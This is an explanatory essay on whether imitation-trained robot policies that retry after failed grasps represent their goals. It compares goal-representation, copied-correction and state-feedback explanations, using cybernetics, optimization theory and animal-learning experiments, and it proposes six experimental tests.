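# Do Retries and Recoveries Show That an Imitation-Trained Robot Represents Its Goal?

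## Behaviour cloning and three explanations of a robot's retry

Behaviour cloning trains robots by supervised learning from human demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task, usually by remote control, while a computer records the camera images, the joint sensor readings and the person's commanded movement at each moment. A neural network then learns to output each recorded movement when it receives the sensor data recorded at the same moment. Roboticists call the trained network a policy. It never receives a reward for finishing the task.

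Suppose such a policy controls a robot arm that closes its gripper on a cup. The cup slips out and lands upright on the table. The arm opens its gripper, moves back over the cup, closes the gripper again and lifts. If a person did this, we would assume they wanted the cup and noticed it was missing. For the arm, that assumption needs evidence, because quite different mechanisms would produce the same movements. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robotics, uses a missed grasp of a cup as its running example. It points out that the miss alone does not reveal its cause, since the position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the execution late. Likewise, the recovery alone does not reveal which mechanism produced it.

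### What the loss contains

Write $o$ for an observation, $a$ for the action that the demonstrator took, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of recorded pairs and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to that action. Training then minimises the following loss, here in the notation of *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026):

$$\mathcal{L}_{BC}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)\right]$$

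Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, given the sensor readings. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) derives the same objective by seeking the policy whose actions differ least from the expert's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. This divergence is the sum of the loss above and a term that depends only on the expert. Changing $\theta$ does not affect that term, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising the loss.

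This formula has no term for whether the cup is in the gripper. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes behaviour cloning as learning a mapping from states to actions "without explicitly modeling the reward function". The formula gives equal weight to frames in which the demonstrator fumbles and frames in which they grip well. Success affects training only through the choice of recordings, since people who collect demonstrations often discard the failed ones.

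A cloned network may still represent an outcome, because the loss determines which outputs are good but not how the network produces them. If the demonstrator's movements depend on where the cup has to go, an internal state that encodes the destination may help to predict them. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) works through a simple case of this kind. The demonstrator controls a linear system, $s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t$ plus noise, by the feedback rule $a_t = -Ks_t$. To predict the action $t'$ steps ahead, the learner has to output $-K(A-BK)^{t'}s_t$, so it must implicitly learn how the system moves under control, although the loss has no term for dynamics. The same example also supports the sceptic, because with a suitable $K$ the rule brings the state back towards zero after every disturbance, even though it doesn't contain zero as a target that one could set to another value.

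An engineer also can't tell from a low loss whether the arm will recover. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies in simulation on scripted demonstrations that imitate the statistics of human ones. Success rates generally held steady or rose while the loss on held-out demonstrations grew. In another experiment, they changed only the scale of the policy's input features, and success rates differed substantially even though the losses were almost identical. Training figures provide little information about what a policy does in situations its own actions create, such as a cup lying where no demonstrator left it.

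### How a policy turns an image into a movement

The simplest cloned policy outputs a single action and learns by minimising squared error, the loss given in *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). It does badly where demonstrators did different things in the same situation, because it learns to average their actions. If half of them went left around an obstacle and half went right, the average goes straight into it.

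A diffusion policy avoids the averaging by starting from random numbers. At time $t$ it encodes the latest observations as $O_t$ and draws a sequence of pure noise, $A_t^K$, with the length of a short movement. A network estimates how much of this sequence is noise, the program subtracts a portion of the estimate, and the cycle repeats $K$ times:

$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A_t^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

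Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the size of each step, and the last term adds a little new noise. The final round produces a sequence of robot commands. To train the network, engineers add a known amount of noise to a demonstrated sequence and teach the network to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the observation. This is still imitation, because a smaller prediction error tightens a bound on the divergence between demonstrated and generated actions. On their physical robots, Chi and colleagues used 100 rounds in training and 10 at run time, and those 10 rounds took about a tenth of a second.

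In a task where the arm could push a T-shaped block from either side, different random starting noise led the policy to different sides. A second grasp of the same cup from the same image can therefore differ from a failed first grasp in angle or approach, even if the policy retains no trace of the failure.

The output sequence is called an action chunk. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, introduced chunking to stop small errors from accumulating. Their policy predicts the target joint positions for the next $k$ time steps. Their robot runs at 50 steps per second, so a chunk of 25 actions lasts half a second, and if the arm executes the whole chunk, no new image affects its movement during that time. In a smoother variant, the policy predicts a new chunk at every step and averages the overlapping predictions, giving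 the oldest the most weight, so a prediction from before the slip can still affect the movement after it. Chunk length therefore affects how soon a retry can begin.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, adds an instruction to the policy's input. Developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on robot recordings with written labels such as "put the cup on the shelf". The policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the instruction, and the cloning loss is otherwise unchanged. Many VLAs generate their chunks by flow matching, a method related to diffusion that also transforms noise into actions. Park and Levine call flow-based cloning with chunks a standard objective in current large-scale systems.

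### Three candidate explanations

According to the goal-representation account, some internal state of the policy represents the outcome, such as the cup being in the gripper, and the choice of action depends on that state. After the slip, the arm grasps again because grasping leads to that outcome. If the account is right, altering the internal state would change which outcome the arm tries to bring about. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed stricter tests of goal-directedness, but the minimum requirement is that action depends on a representation of the outcome.

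The copied-correction account attributes the goal to the demonstrator. People operating a robot sometimes drop a cup, open the gripper and try again. The recording enters the training data, and the policy reproduces the whole manoeuvre in a similar scene. Some datasets include such episodes by design. Park and Levine's scripted demonstrator occasionally makes a mistake and recovers, and Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, include human corrections in the pretraining data of a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

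State feedback can explain a retry without an internal goal or a recorded failure. The policy starts every prediction from the current observation. Once the cup stands on the table below an open gripper, the image resembles the many training images that preceded an ordinary first grasp, so the policy outputs the same actions as on a first attempt: approach, close, lift.

These accounts are compatible. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mixture of copying and feedback, in which a diffusion policy trained on little data finds the training image closest to the current one, replays the actions that went with it, then does the same with the next image. A policy might also represent a goal and use it to choose among copied corrections. Evidence for copying therefore does not rule out a goal representation, but a retry that copying and feedback already explain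 is no further evidence for one.

| Condition | Goal representation | Copied correction | State feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data contain no corrections | Retries persist, even after unfamiliar failures, as far as motor skill allows | Retries disappear | Retries persist only where the failed scene resembles the start of an attempt |
| Someone moves the cup | The arm goes to the new position | The arm repeats the demonstrated correction, at the old position if the demonstrators' cups stayed put | The arm goes to the new position if the view is familiar |
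| Someone removes the cup | The arm searches or stops | An empty gripper may still trigger the correction | The arm does whatever accompanied the most similar image |
| The same attempt has failed five times | The arm changes its method or gives up, provided that the policy has a record of the failures | The arm repeats the correction, unless demonstrators switched methods after repeated failures | The arm repeats itself, apart from chance and changes in the scene |

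If the training data contain no corrections, state feedback alone should often make the arm lift and carry nothing after a missed grasp, because in recordings of successful grasps a closed gripper near the table comes just before the lift. *FoRe* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from failed grasps, relies on the same resemblance, simulating the situation after a miss by placing the robot in poses from the early part of the carrying phase. It then trains a separate retry policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), on the grounds that successful demonstrations offer limited guidance for retries. State feedback could still produce a retry indirectly, if the arm carries nothing to the shelf, opens its gripper there, returns, and faces a scene like the one at the start. But if the gripper reopened immediately after the miss, and the policy's data truly contained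 no corrections, the retry would be harder to explain without a goal.

Observed behaviour does not fit neatly into any column. Chi and colleagues' policy for turning a mug upside down re-grasped dropped mugs when necessary, "although never demonstrated". Its demonstrations did, however, include several kinds of grasp, pushes and local adjustments of the grip. In the same paper, a policy for unrolling a mat succeeded in 75% of 20 trials. It failed mainly when it missed the first grasp and then kept repeating the same behaviour. If the mug result is evidence for a goal representation, the mat result must be evidence against one, unless a lack of skill with mats explains it.

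Moving the cup is a weak test, because an arm guided by a goal and an arm guided by state feedback would both follow a visible cup. Removing the cup separates the two explanations better, but it shows the policy a scene unlike anything in training, which can distort the result. He and colleagues trained a cup-grasping policy on 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position, and scored its output so that 1 meant an exact replay of a training sequence and 0.5 a path halfway between the two nearest. The score stayed close to 1 when they added distracting objects, and the policy produced a near copy of a training sequence even when shown a picture of a cat or a dog. An arm that grasps at empty air may therefore be falling back on a default, which is little evidence of how the policy handles an ordinary scene. The finding comes from a single task with very sparse data, and He and colleagues say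 that larger datasets may bring real generalisation.

### Policies that receive a goal and policies that see only the scene

The standard diffusion policy has no goal input. Chi and colleagues removed the goal conditioning of an earlier design and note that one could add it back through the observation input. In their simulated block-pushing task, the target area never moves, so every demonstration ends in the same outcome. The demonstrations are therefore consistent both with a policy that represents "block on target" and with one that holds a fixed rule for each arrangement of block and arm. To show that the policy represents a goal, one has to find the representation inside the network or change the scene and infer it from the policy's response.

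Other policies receive the goal from outside, as an image of the desired final scene or as a written instruction. Finding a state in a vision-language-action model that encodes its instruction is hardly informative, since the instruction is one of its inputs. The open question is how the instruction affects the policy's actions. "Put the cup on the shelf" might specify an outcome that the policy pursues by whatever movement fits, or it might act as a label that selects one family of demonstrated movements. An experimenter can probe the difference by keeping the scene fixed and changing the instruction, which is impossible with an unconditioned policy. The instruction may also have no effect. If each scene in the training data came with only one instruction, the image alone predicts the action, so the policy can minimize the loss without using the words.

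*LTM* (2026) tested a robot that was told to move one, two, three or four objects out of a box. A version of the VLA π0.5 without memory succeeded in 11.25% of trials on average. It tended to keep picking until about as many objects remained in the box as had remained, on average, during data collection. It acted as if a familiar-looking box were the end point, whatever number the instruction gave. With a memory of the interaction, the success rate rose to 82.5%. The version without memory had no record of completed transfers to compare with the requested number, so its failure may reflect missing information more than a missing goal.

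A retry in a VLA can also come from a high-level policy. In the system of Torne and colleagues, this policy writes a short subtask instruction, and a low-level policy turns it into movement. If the high-level policy issues "pick up the cup" again after a miss, the low-level policy is responding to a new command, and studying the low-level policy alone would not reveal the source of the retry.

### Why a policy without memory cannot register a retry

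Many VLAs take only the current observation and the instruction as input. If such a policy receives identical observations before its first and sixth grasp attempts, it assigns the same probabilities to the same actions both times, because the five failures in between are not part of its input. *MemBodied* (Pala, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem temporal state aliasing, in which similar current observations may require different actions depending on what happened before.

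A real scene is seldom identical after a failed grasp, which may tip the cup over or push it a few centimetres. The policy can respond to the tipped cup, but only as part of the present scene. Sampling noise also varies the policy's actions, so a later attempt may succeed by luck. Some policies also take the last few frames as input, which may include the slip, but those frames are soon replaced by newer ones. Without such traces of the failure, the policy keeps repeating the attempt. *FAR* (2026) starts from the observation that running the same policy again after a failure often repeats the same mistake.

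The argument limits what a memoryless policy can register about its past, but it doesn't settle whether the policy represents a goal. A policy could represent the goal "cup in gripper" at every step and still treat each attempt as its first. So repeating an attempt after five failures counts against a goal representation only if the policy had access to those failures.

Giving it that access takes more than adding past frames to the input. In Park and Levine's simulations, policies with a history of past states fitted the demonstrations more closely but performed worse, possibly because they learned to repeat their own previous action. Pala and colleagues found a similar pattern in Battery Try, a simulated task that requires information from several past events. Their memoryless policy succeeded in 16% of 50 trials, a version with a stack of past frames in 4%, and a version with a purpose-built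 memory in 40%. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robot logs in which the policy records that it did not secure the object, issues a subtask to reopen the gripper and tries again. The failure influences the next action here, but a change of method after a recorded failure can still be a copied correction if the demonstrators changed methods at the same point.

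Memoryless policies also repeat steps that succeeded. In a block-arranging task in *ActiveArena* (2026), π0.5 had to place a medium block beside a large one and then look for a small one. It went back to the medium block and manipulated it repeatedly, because the scene still looked like one in which a robot handles that block. If the block had slipped first, the same movements would have looked like persistence.

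## What would show that a robot represents an outcome

Scientists disagreed about whether persistence shows a goal long before anyone trained robots on demonstrations. Researchers in feedback control held that pursuing a goal just means steadily returning to the same end. Psychologists who study animal learning set a stricter standard, because two animals can persist in the same way for different reasons.

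### Purpose defined by feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, defined purpose by an object's output, meaning the changes it produces around it, and by how that output depends on outside events. Their definition does not refer to anything inside the object. It counts behaviour as purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a purpose in this sense, while a clock serves its maker's purpose but has none of its own, because its movement approaches no final condition.

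The torpedo works by negative feedback. The error between its course and the target determines how it steers, and each correction reduces the error. A retry fits this pattern well. When the cup is below the open gripper, the gap between them determines the next movement, which closes the gap. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a snake that strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from its eyes could alter the strike once it has begun. Similarly, a robot arm that executes a whole action chunk before it takes in a new image can't use vision to correct its movement during the chunk, though it does work by feedback over several chunks.

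The definition doesn't require success, so an arm that kept swinging past the cup would still have a purpose. Feedback that overcorrects produces wider and wider swings, which "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares to the movements of patients with cerebellar disease. When such a patient brings a glass of water to the mouth, the hand oscillates more and more until the water spills.

The glass of water example also introduces an inner selection of purpose, which the definition leaves out. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that when people decide to drink, they select a purpose and the muscles follow. An experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex activates the muscles without activating the purpose. An inner state that selects an end is therefore different from one that only produces a movement, and a record of inputs and outputs during an ordinary reach would not show which one caused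 it.

Seven years later, the philosopher Richard Taylor criticized the definition in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that under it, a motionless object would "behave" whenever things moved around it, and that the definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which is never defined. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, as almost any two things do. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a machine's movements without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The same problem arises with the robot arm. A successful run ends with the cup on the shelf, the gripper empty, and the arm in the posture in which the demonstrations ended. All three are final conditions, and an observer chooses "cup on the shelf" as the goal because the observer knows what the demonstrators wanted.

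In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor by asking what important difference it would make to the analysis of a car chasing a man whether a driver or a set of sensors and controls was steering it. It may make no difference to an account of the car's path, but it would matter if the man climbed a tree, because the driver could get out and wait. The answer therefore depends partly on how far one is willing to change the circumstances before judging.

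### Recovery as the whole of goal pursuit

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate to reduce an error. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later steps correct it and the final answer is the same. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

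For the robot, the system includes the arm, the policy, the cup and the table, and nobody has to locate a goal in any one part. A tree also qualifies, since it regrows after losing a branch or even its trunk, although no part of the tree directs the rest. Flint thinks people demand a central intention because they project their picture of their own minds onto other systems.

This gives a strong case for counting recovery as goal pursuit. Someone who puts a robot in a kitchen wants to know where the cup will end up after a child knocks it over, and they can work that out from the extent of the basin without knowing what happens inside the network. The definition also requires far more than a lucky retry. Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system withstands and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls back after a push but stops at a barrier, whereas a capable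 robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Flint places the ball and the robot on a continuous scale. If a robot brought the cup to the shelf through every disturbance anyone could devise, a sceptic who still denied that it was pursuing a goal would have to say what was missing and why it mattered. On this view, recovery under disturbance is what goal pursuit consists of, rather than evidence for it, and representing the outcome is one of several ways to build a system that recovers.

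The observer's choices still matter, as they did for Taylor. Readers of Flint's essay objected that a metal bar would qualify, because its temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution. Cloned policies pose a more specific problem, because every candidate explanation of a retry implies a basin of attraction. With copied corrections, the basin is about as wide as the range of mistakes the demonstrators made. With state feedback, it covers the scenes that resemble the training images. A goal representation would also produce a basin. Measuring the basin shows how reliable the robot is, but it may not rule out any of the three explanations.

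### What a lever press depends on

The sceptic might be looking for a distinction that animal psychologists draw. A rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. As long as the lever delivers food and the rat is hungry, the two kinds of pressing look alike. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, restate their 1990 standard that an animal's action warrants an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it rests on an instrumental belief and a desire, which interact rationally. The animal must believe that the action causes a particular outcome and desire that outcome when it acts. Psychologists call lever pressing a habit if it depends on neither the belief nor the desire.

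Outcome devaluation tests the desire. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. They then conditioned the experimental group to avoid the food it had worked for, and the control group to avoid the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, they did this by pairing eating with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. When the rats were given the lever again, but pressing it produced no food, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

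The control group rules out the explanation that illness simply makes rats sluggish, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were of similar strength. Withholding food in the final test matters just as much, because otherwise the rats could have learned during the test that pressing led to food they now disliked. Since no food appeared, the drop had to come from combining their knowledge of which food pressing used to bring with their new dislike of it. The result depends on the amount of training. *Investigating habits*, a review of this research, reports the drop in rats whose training had not gone far beyond mastery of the task. A rat pressing out of habit keeps pressing, as *The three principles of action* describes.

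Contingency degradation tests the belief that an action brings a reward. After an animal learns that an action earns a reward, the experimenter starts giving the same reward whether or not the animal acts. The reward is as attractive as before, but the action no longer makes much difference to getting it. The review *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals typically then act less often, which indicates that they keep track of the link between action and outcome. In *Controlling one's world*, the experimenters trained marmosets to perform two actions, each for a different juice. After two days of ordinary sessions, they ran two days in which free juice was also available. They counted a marmoset as goal-directed if it performed an action less when the free juice was the one that action earned than when it was the other juice. Both conditions included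 free juice, so the comparison controls for thirst and for distraction by the free juice.

An animal can pass one test without passing the other. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes rats given the drug MK-801 whose responding remained sensitive to the outcome's value but apparently not to whether their action caused it. Food-related cues may have attracted them directly, without any knowledge of what pressing does. In one experiment in *Stimulus control of habits*, rats chose the correct lever for each signal but were insensitive to devaluation, although a second experiment found sensitivity to it. Choosing the right response to a signal therefore doesn't prove that an animal represents the outcome, and the same caution applies to a robot that follows the instruction "put the cup on the shelf".

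A negative result is also ambiguous. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, then injected half of them with lithium chloride immediately and half six hours later, too late for the illness to devalue the sucrose. In the unrewarded test, the immediate group performed the second action less than the delayed group but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again after the illness also performed the first action less. The experimenters conclude that devaluation affects the action nearer to the reward by a more direct route, while the earlier action depends on the rat's experience of the sucrose's new value. If they had measured only the first action, in rats that had not tasted the sucrose again, they might have concluded that no outcome was involved.

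The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has beliefs and desires, because researchers can always revise some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accept this but insist that researchers must be able to say when an intentional explanation is unacceptable. Otherwise, they argue, sunflowers that turn to the light will qualify for one. Ordinary success is weak evidence, they explain, because evolution makes unthinking behaviour look rational in an animal's natural circumstances, so the experimenter has to test the animal where its actions no longer have their usual consequences. Demonstrations similarly make a cloned policy's behaviour look purposeful in familiar scenes.

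### When persistence misleads

In a classic 1938 study, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described how a greylag goose retrieves an egg from outside its nest. The goose hooks its bill over the egg and pulls it back, steering with small sideways movements as the egg wobbles. If someone takes the egg away after the pull has begun, the goose keeps drawing its empty bill towards the nest, but the sideways movements mostly stop. The steering therefore depends on feedback from the egg, while the pull runs to completion without it. Someone who watched only successful retrievals would see the goose correct every deviation until the egg was home, and would attribute the whole behaviour to the goal of getting it there.

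The empty pull does not prove that the goose had no goal when it began. Many fast or practised movements are hard to stop once they have started, as the snake's strike shows. The same caution applies to a robot that closes its gripper where a cup used to be, if it is still executing an action chunk predicted before the cup disappeared. The evidence has to come from the robot's next prediction, which follows a new image.

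A pigeon studied by Heyes and Dickinson had learned that a small visual signal preceded food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Pecking gradually died out, food again followed the signal, and pecking returned. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials. It resumed pecking after trials in which it had obtained food by not pecking. This counts against Allen and Bekoff's suggestion that an animal might reasonably go on believing in an action that still seems to bring food some of the time.

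State feedback could trap a robot in a similar cycle. Suppose the arm pushes the cup out of reach as it approaches, then withdraws. The view now resembles the start of a demonstration, so the policy outputs the approach again. The repeated approach would look like determination, even though it keeps the cup out of reach.

### Six tests for a robot

The procedures used with animals must be adapted for robots. A cloned policy has no hunger to satisfy and no reward to spoil, so an experimenter cannot devalue the cup for it. The nearest equivalent is to change the instruction or an internal state that is supposed to specify the outcome. Contingency degradation requires learning during the experiment, which a policy with fixed parameters and no memory cannot do, whether or not it represents a goal. The following tests are ordered roughly from weak to strong.

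1. The arm recovers from a disturbance. Success excludes none of the three explanations. It excludes only a machine that replays a recording without regard to the scene. A single recovery is weaker still. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues that an observer needs whole classes of sensory input to interpret an animal's behaviour and that "one-shot deals are uninterpretable". For the arm, that means varying how the cup falls, where it lands and what else is on the table.

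2. The arm follows a moved target. This can exclude copied correction, provided that no demonstrator made a similar correction towards the new position. State feedback remains, since it too would follow a visible cup. Intercepting a rolling cup looks more impressive. Rosenblueth and colleagues place a cat that runs to where a mouse will be above an amoeba that merely follows a source. But human demonstrators also aim ahead of moving objects, so a policy with a few past frames could learn prediction by copying.

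3. The arm stops when the outcome is already reached or has become impossible. If the cup is on the shelf before the arm starts, stopping excludes a correction that simply runs through like the goose's pull. State feedback predicts stopping too, because demonstrations end with a cup on the shelf and a motionless arm. Removing the cup altogether is a harder test, but an empty table may resemble those final frames, and the policy may also stall at any strange image. The control group of Adams and Dickinson suggests a remedy for the second problem: remove an irrelevant object of the same size and see whether the arm stops then as well. The test excludes state feedback only if stopping is specific to the cup and no similar scene in the training data came with stopping. If the arm does not stop, one also has to ask what the policy registers. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*,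 notes that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks. A policy that still encodes a cup on the table could grasp at empty air in pursuit of a goal.

4. The arm changes its method after repeated failure. If the scene looks the same before each attempt and the change is too regular to come from sampling noise, this excludes feedback from the current image alone. To exclude a copied change of method as well, the experimenter has to cause failures of a kind that no demonstrator met. The new method should also suit the way the old one failed, and it should last. The pigeon abandoned pecking too, but only until food returned.

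5. The arm reaches the same outcome by means that nobody demonstrated. Suppose that the usual grasps fail and the arm slides a finger through the handle, or tilts the cup against a wall to get underneath it. No recording contains the movement, so the policy cannot have copied it whole. State feedback could still assemble it from familiar pieces, each called up by the scene that the previous piece produced, which is a possible account of the mug that Chi and colleagues' policy re-grasped without a demonstrated re-grasp. The test becomes convincing when several new means lead to one outcome and familiar pieces cannot account for them. That is difficult to establish for a VLA with a very large training set. Work on animals gives another reason for caution. *What can associative learning do for planning?* reports simulations in which a simple learning model reproduced key patterns from planning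 experiments with orangutans, bonobos and ravens. The model assigned learned values to situations and behaviours. A cloned policy learns without rewards, so the model does not describe it, but flexible behaviour in these animals had seemed to require planning as well.

6. The arm changes its aim when someone alters its inner state. Flint calls the corresponding property retargetability: a microscopic change to the system gives it a different target, and it remains an optimizing system. Changing a few memory registers could make a robot carry a vase somewhere else. No microscopic change to a ball will normally make it roll to a new place in the valley, and changing what a tree grows into would mean editing the genes in all its cells. For a cloned policy, the experimenter keeps the scene and the instruction fixed, alters the internal state that supposedly represents "cup on the shelf", and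 checks whether the arm now takes the cup to the sink. A positive result can exclude copied correction and state feedback as complete explanations, because neither attributes the choice of destination to an internal representation of the outcome.

A network could pass the sixth test even if the altered state isn't a goal. Turning up a thermostat's dial or tampering with its thermometer can overheat a room, but only the dial sets the target. Likewise, shifting the network's internal estimate of where the cup is would send the arm to a different place without changing any goal. Even a state that distinguishes shelf from sink might only select between two families of copied movements. The experimenter therefore has to disturb the arm after altering the state. If the arm recovers towards the sink, stops when the cup is already there and finds undemonstrated ways of getting it there, the altered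 state is functioning as a goal. If the arm makes one sink-like movement and then fails to recover, the state may be only a motor command, as with the stimulated cortex. A linear probe cannot supply this evidence because it only reads information from the network.

### One robot, two verdicts

A policy trained on thousands of grasps across a table could pick up the cup after any slip, push or change of position purely by mapping each new image to a suitable movement. It would easily pass the first two tests. It would act with a purpose under the feedback definition and belong to a robust optimizing system under Flint's definition. Under a representational definition it would have no goal, because no internal state would represent the cup being in the gripper. Further recoveries of the same kind would only widen the basin, and the definitions would still give different verdicts.

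The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. A policy may contain a state that represents "cup on the shelf" and depend on it to choose between reaching and waiting, but control its gripper so poorly that one slip ends the attempt. Under the representational definition, it has a goal but lacks the skill to reach it. Under Flint's definition, the robot and its surroundings barely form an optimizing system, because almost any disturbance takes them out of the basin. The mat-unrolling policy described earlier may be an example.

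A third robot would fail Heyes and Dickinson's full standard but still have a goal representation in the minimal sense. Its internal state specifies the cup's destination, and altering that state redirects the arm, but the robot does not represent which actions cause which outcomes and cannot learn that an action has stopped working. Butterfill concludes in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* that there are at least two kinds of purposive action, because no single model fits every case. The first robot's wide basin is more useful for predicting whether the cup will reach the shelf tomorrow. Redirecting the cup to the sink by changing an internal state would require the third robot, because the first has no such state.

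## Observed retries and how often policies recover

Most of the published evidence comes from the weakest kind of test, in which a robot fails or someone disturbs it and an observer watches whether it carries on. Since 2019, several research groups have described retries that nobody programmed, and other groups have later counted how often policies recover. Cloned policies do retry, but on a cheap physical arm the best of four policies recovered from fewer than one failure in three.

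### Retries that nobody programmed

*Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) reported an early case on a simulated desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. Operators steered the arm in virtual reality and did whatever interested them, such as pushing the door with the block or dropping the block off the table, rather than demonstrating tasks. For training, a program took short clips from these recordings, treated the last image of each clip as a goal and taught the policy to reproduce the actions that led there. At test time, the policy received an image of the desired scene. About once a second, it also drew a new "latent plan", a set of numbers that represents one way of getting from the current scene to the goal.

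Given an image of the closed door, the policy failed to close it twice and succeeded on the third attempt. In another run, it had to lift an upright block, but it missed, knocked the block over and then picked it up from where it lay. Policies trained only on expert demonstrations (100 for each of 18 tasks) did not retry. Lynch and colleagues call this qualitative evidence and give no counts. Picking up the fallen block is weak evidence that the policy changed its method, because the scene had changed too.

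Their explanation has two parts, and neither requires the policy to represent a goal. The first is that play is "incompletely functional", with misses and clumsy moves. An operator lifting a block out of a drawer may drop it and pick it straight back up. Anyone compiling expert demonstrations would discard that recording, but a play dataset keeps it. This is the copied-correction account, proposed by the same researchers who described the retrying as emergent. The second is that, for the same recording time, play reached 4.2 times as many regions of the possible object arrangements as the expert demonstrations did. A failed attempt is therefore less likely to leave the desk in an arrangement absent from the training data, and the policy can use state feedback to continue.

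The comparison with expert training cannot show how much the data mattered, because the policies also differed in their inputs. The play policy received the goal image throughout, while each expert-trained policy received only the current scene and had learned a single task. Three attempts at a door would be equally consistent with a policy that depends on the difference between the door and the goal image and with one that has copied other people's misses. Separating these explanations would require training a policy with goal images on expert recordings and a policy without them on play. Lynch and colleagues also trained a baseline on all the expert demonstrations together, but it received a task number, which identifies a task without showing its outcome.

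The same confound affects the robustness test, in which the gripper started up to 40 centimetres from its usual position. Success fell quickly in the expert-trained policies and more slowly in the play policies, which again had both broader data and a goal image. Even without the retries, it is clear that the play policy's actions depend on a goal. A single network, in a version that received exact object positions, completed 85.5% of trials across the 18 tasks, and only the specified final state identified the task. The retries don't show whether the policy pursues that state by whatever means the situation requires or uses it to select a familiar movement.

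Chi and colleagues gave their diffusion policy no goal input, so their observations avoid this confound. On a physical robot, the policy had to push a T-shaped block onto a target and then move the arm to an end zone. Outside the counted trials, the experimenters disturbed it in three ways. When they waved a hand in front of the camera for a few seconds, the arm jittered but stayed on course. When they shifted the block during the final adjustments, the arm began pushing from the opposite side. When they moved the block after it had reached the target, while the arm was on its way to the end zone, the arm turned back, pushed the block onto the target again and then went to the end zone.

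In this last episode, the arm had finished its job and returned when the result was undone. This rules out a controller that runs through "push" and "withdraw" in a fixed order, because such a controller would have continued to the end zone. The return looks very much like concern for the outcome, but Chi and colleagues interpret it more modestly, as generalisation. They suggest that the policy may be able to produce new behaviour in response to observations it has not seen before. The episode may not require even that, because an image with the block off target and the arm some distance away resembles the beginning of a demonstration, when the arm goes to the block.

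Davies, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EBT-Policy*, offer a direct comparison between two cloned policies, one of which retries. Both learned from the same demonstrations and used the same network design in simulation, but one was a diffusion policy and the other an energy-based policy. In an energy-based policy, the network receives the observation $o$, an optional instruction $\ell$ and a candidate action sequence $a$, and outputs a single number, the energy. Training gives low energy to sequences that suit the observation. To choose a movement, the program starts from a random sequence and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the energy:

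$$a_{i+1} = a_i - \alpha_i \nabla_a E_\theta(\ell, o, a_i)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ sets the step size. The program stops when the slope is almost flat or after a maximum number of steps. Training minimises the squared error between the refined sequence and the demonstrator's, so this is still behaviour cloning. Chi and colleagues point out that each noise-removal step of a diffusion policy can also be read as a step down an energy slope. The diffusion network learns only the slope at each noise level, but the energy-based network calculates the energy itself, which users can monitor during a run.

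The retry occurred in Tool Hang, a simulated task in which the arm has to insert a hook and hang a tool. Both policies began well. When slight contact turned the hook into an unusual position, the diffusion policy released the tool and did not recover. The energy-based policy repositioned the tool and tried again. Its energy rose after the miss and fell as the second attempt succeeded. Davies and colleagues write that this happened consistently in repeated runs, but they show it through example frames and do not report the number of misses, retries or successful retries.

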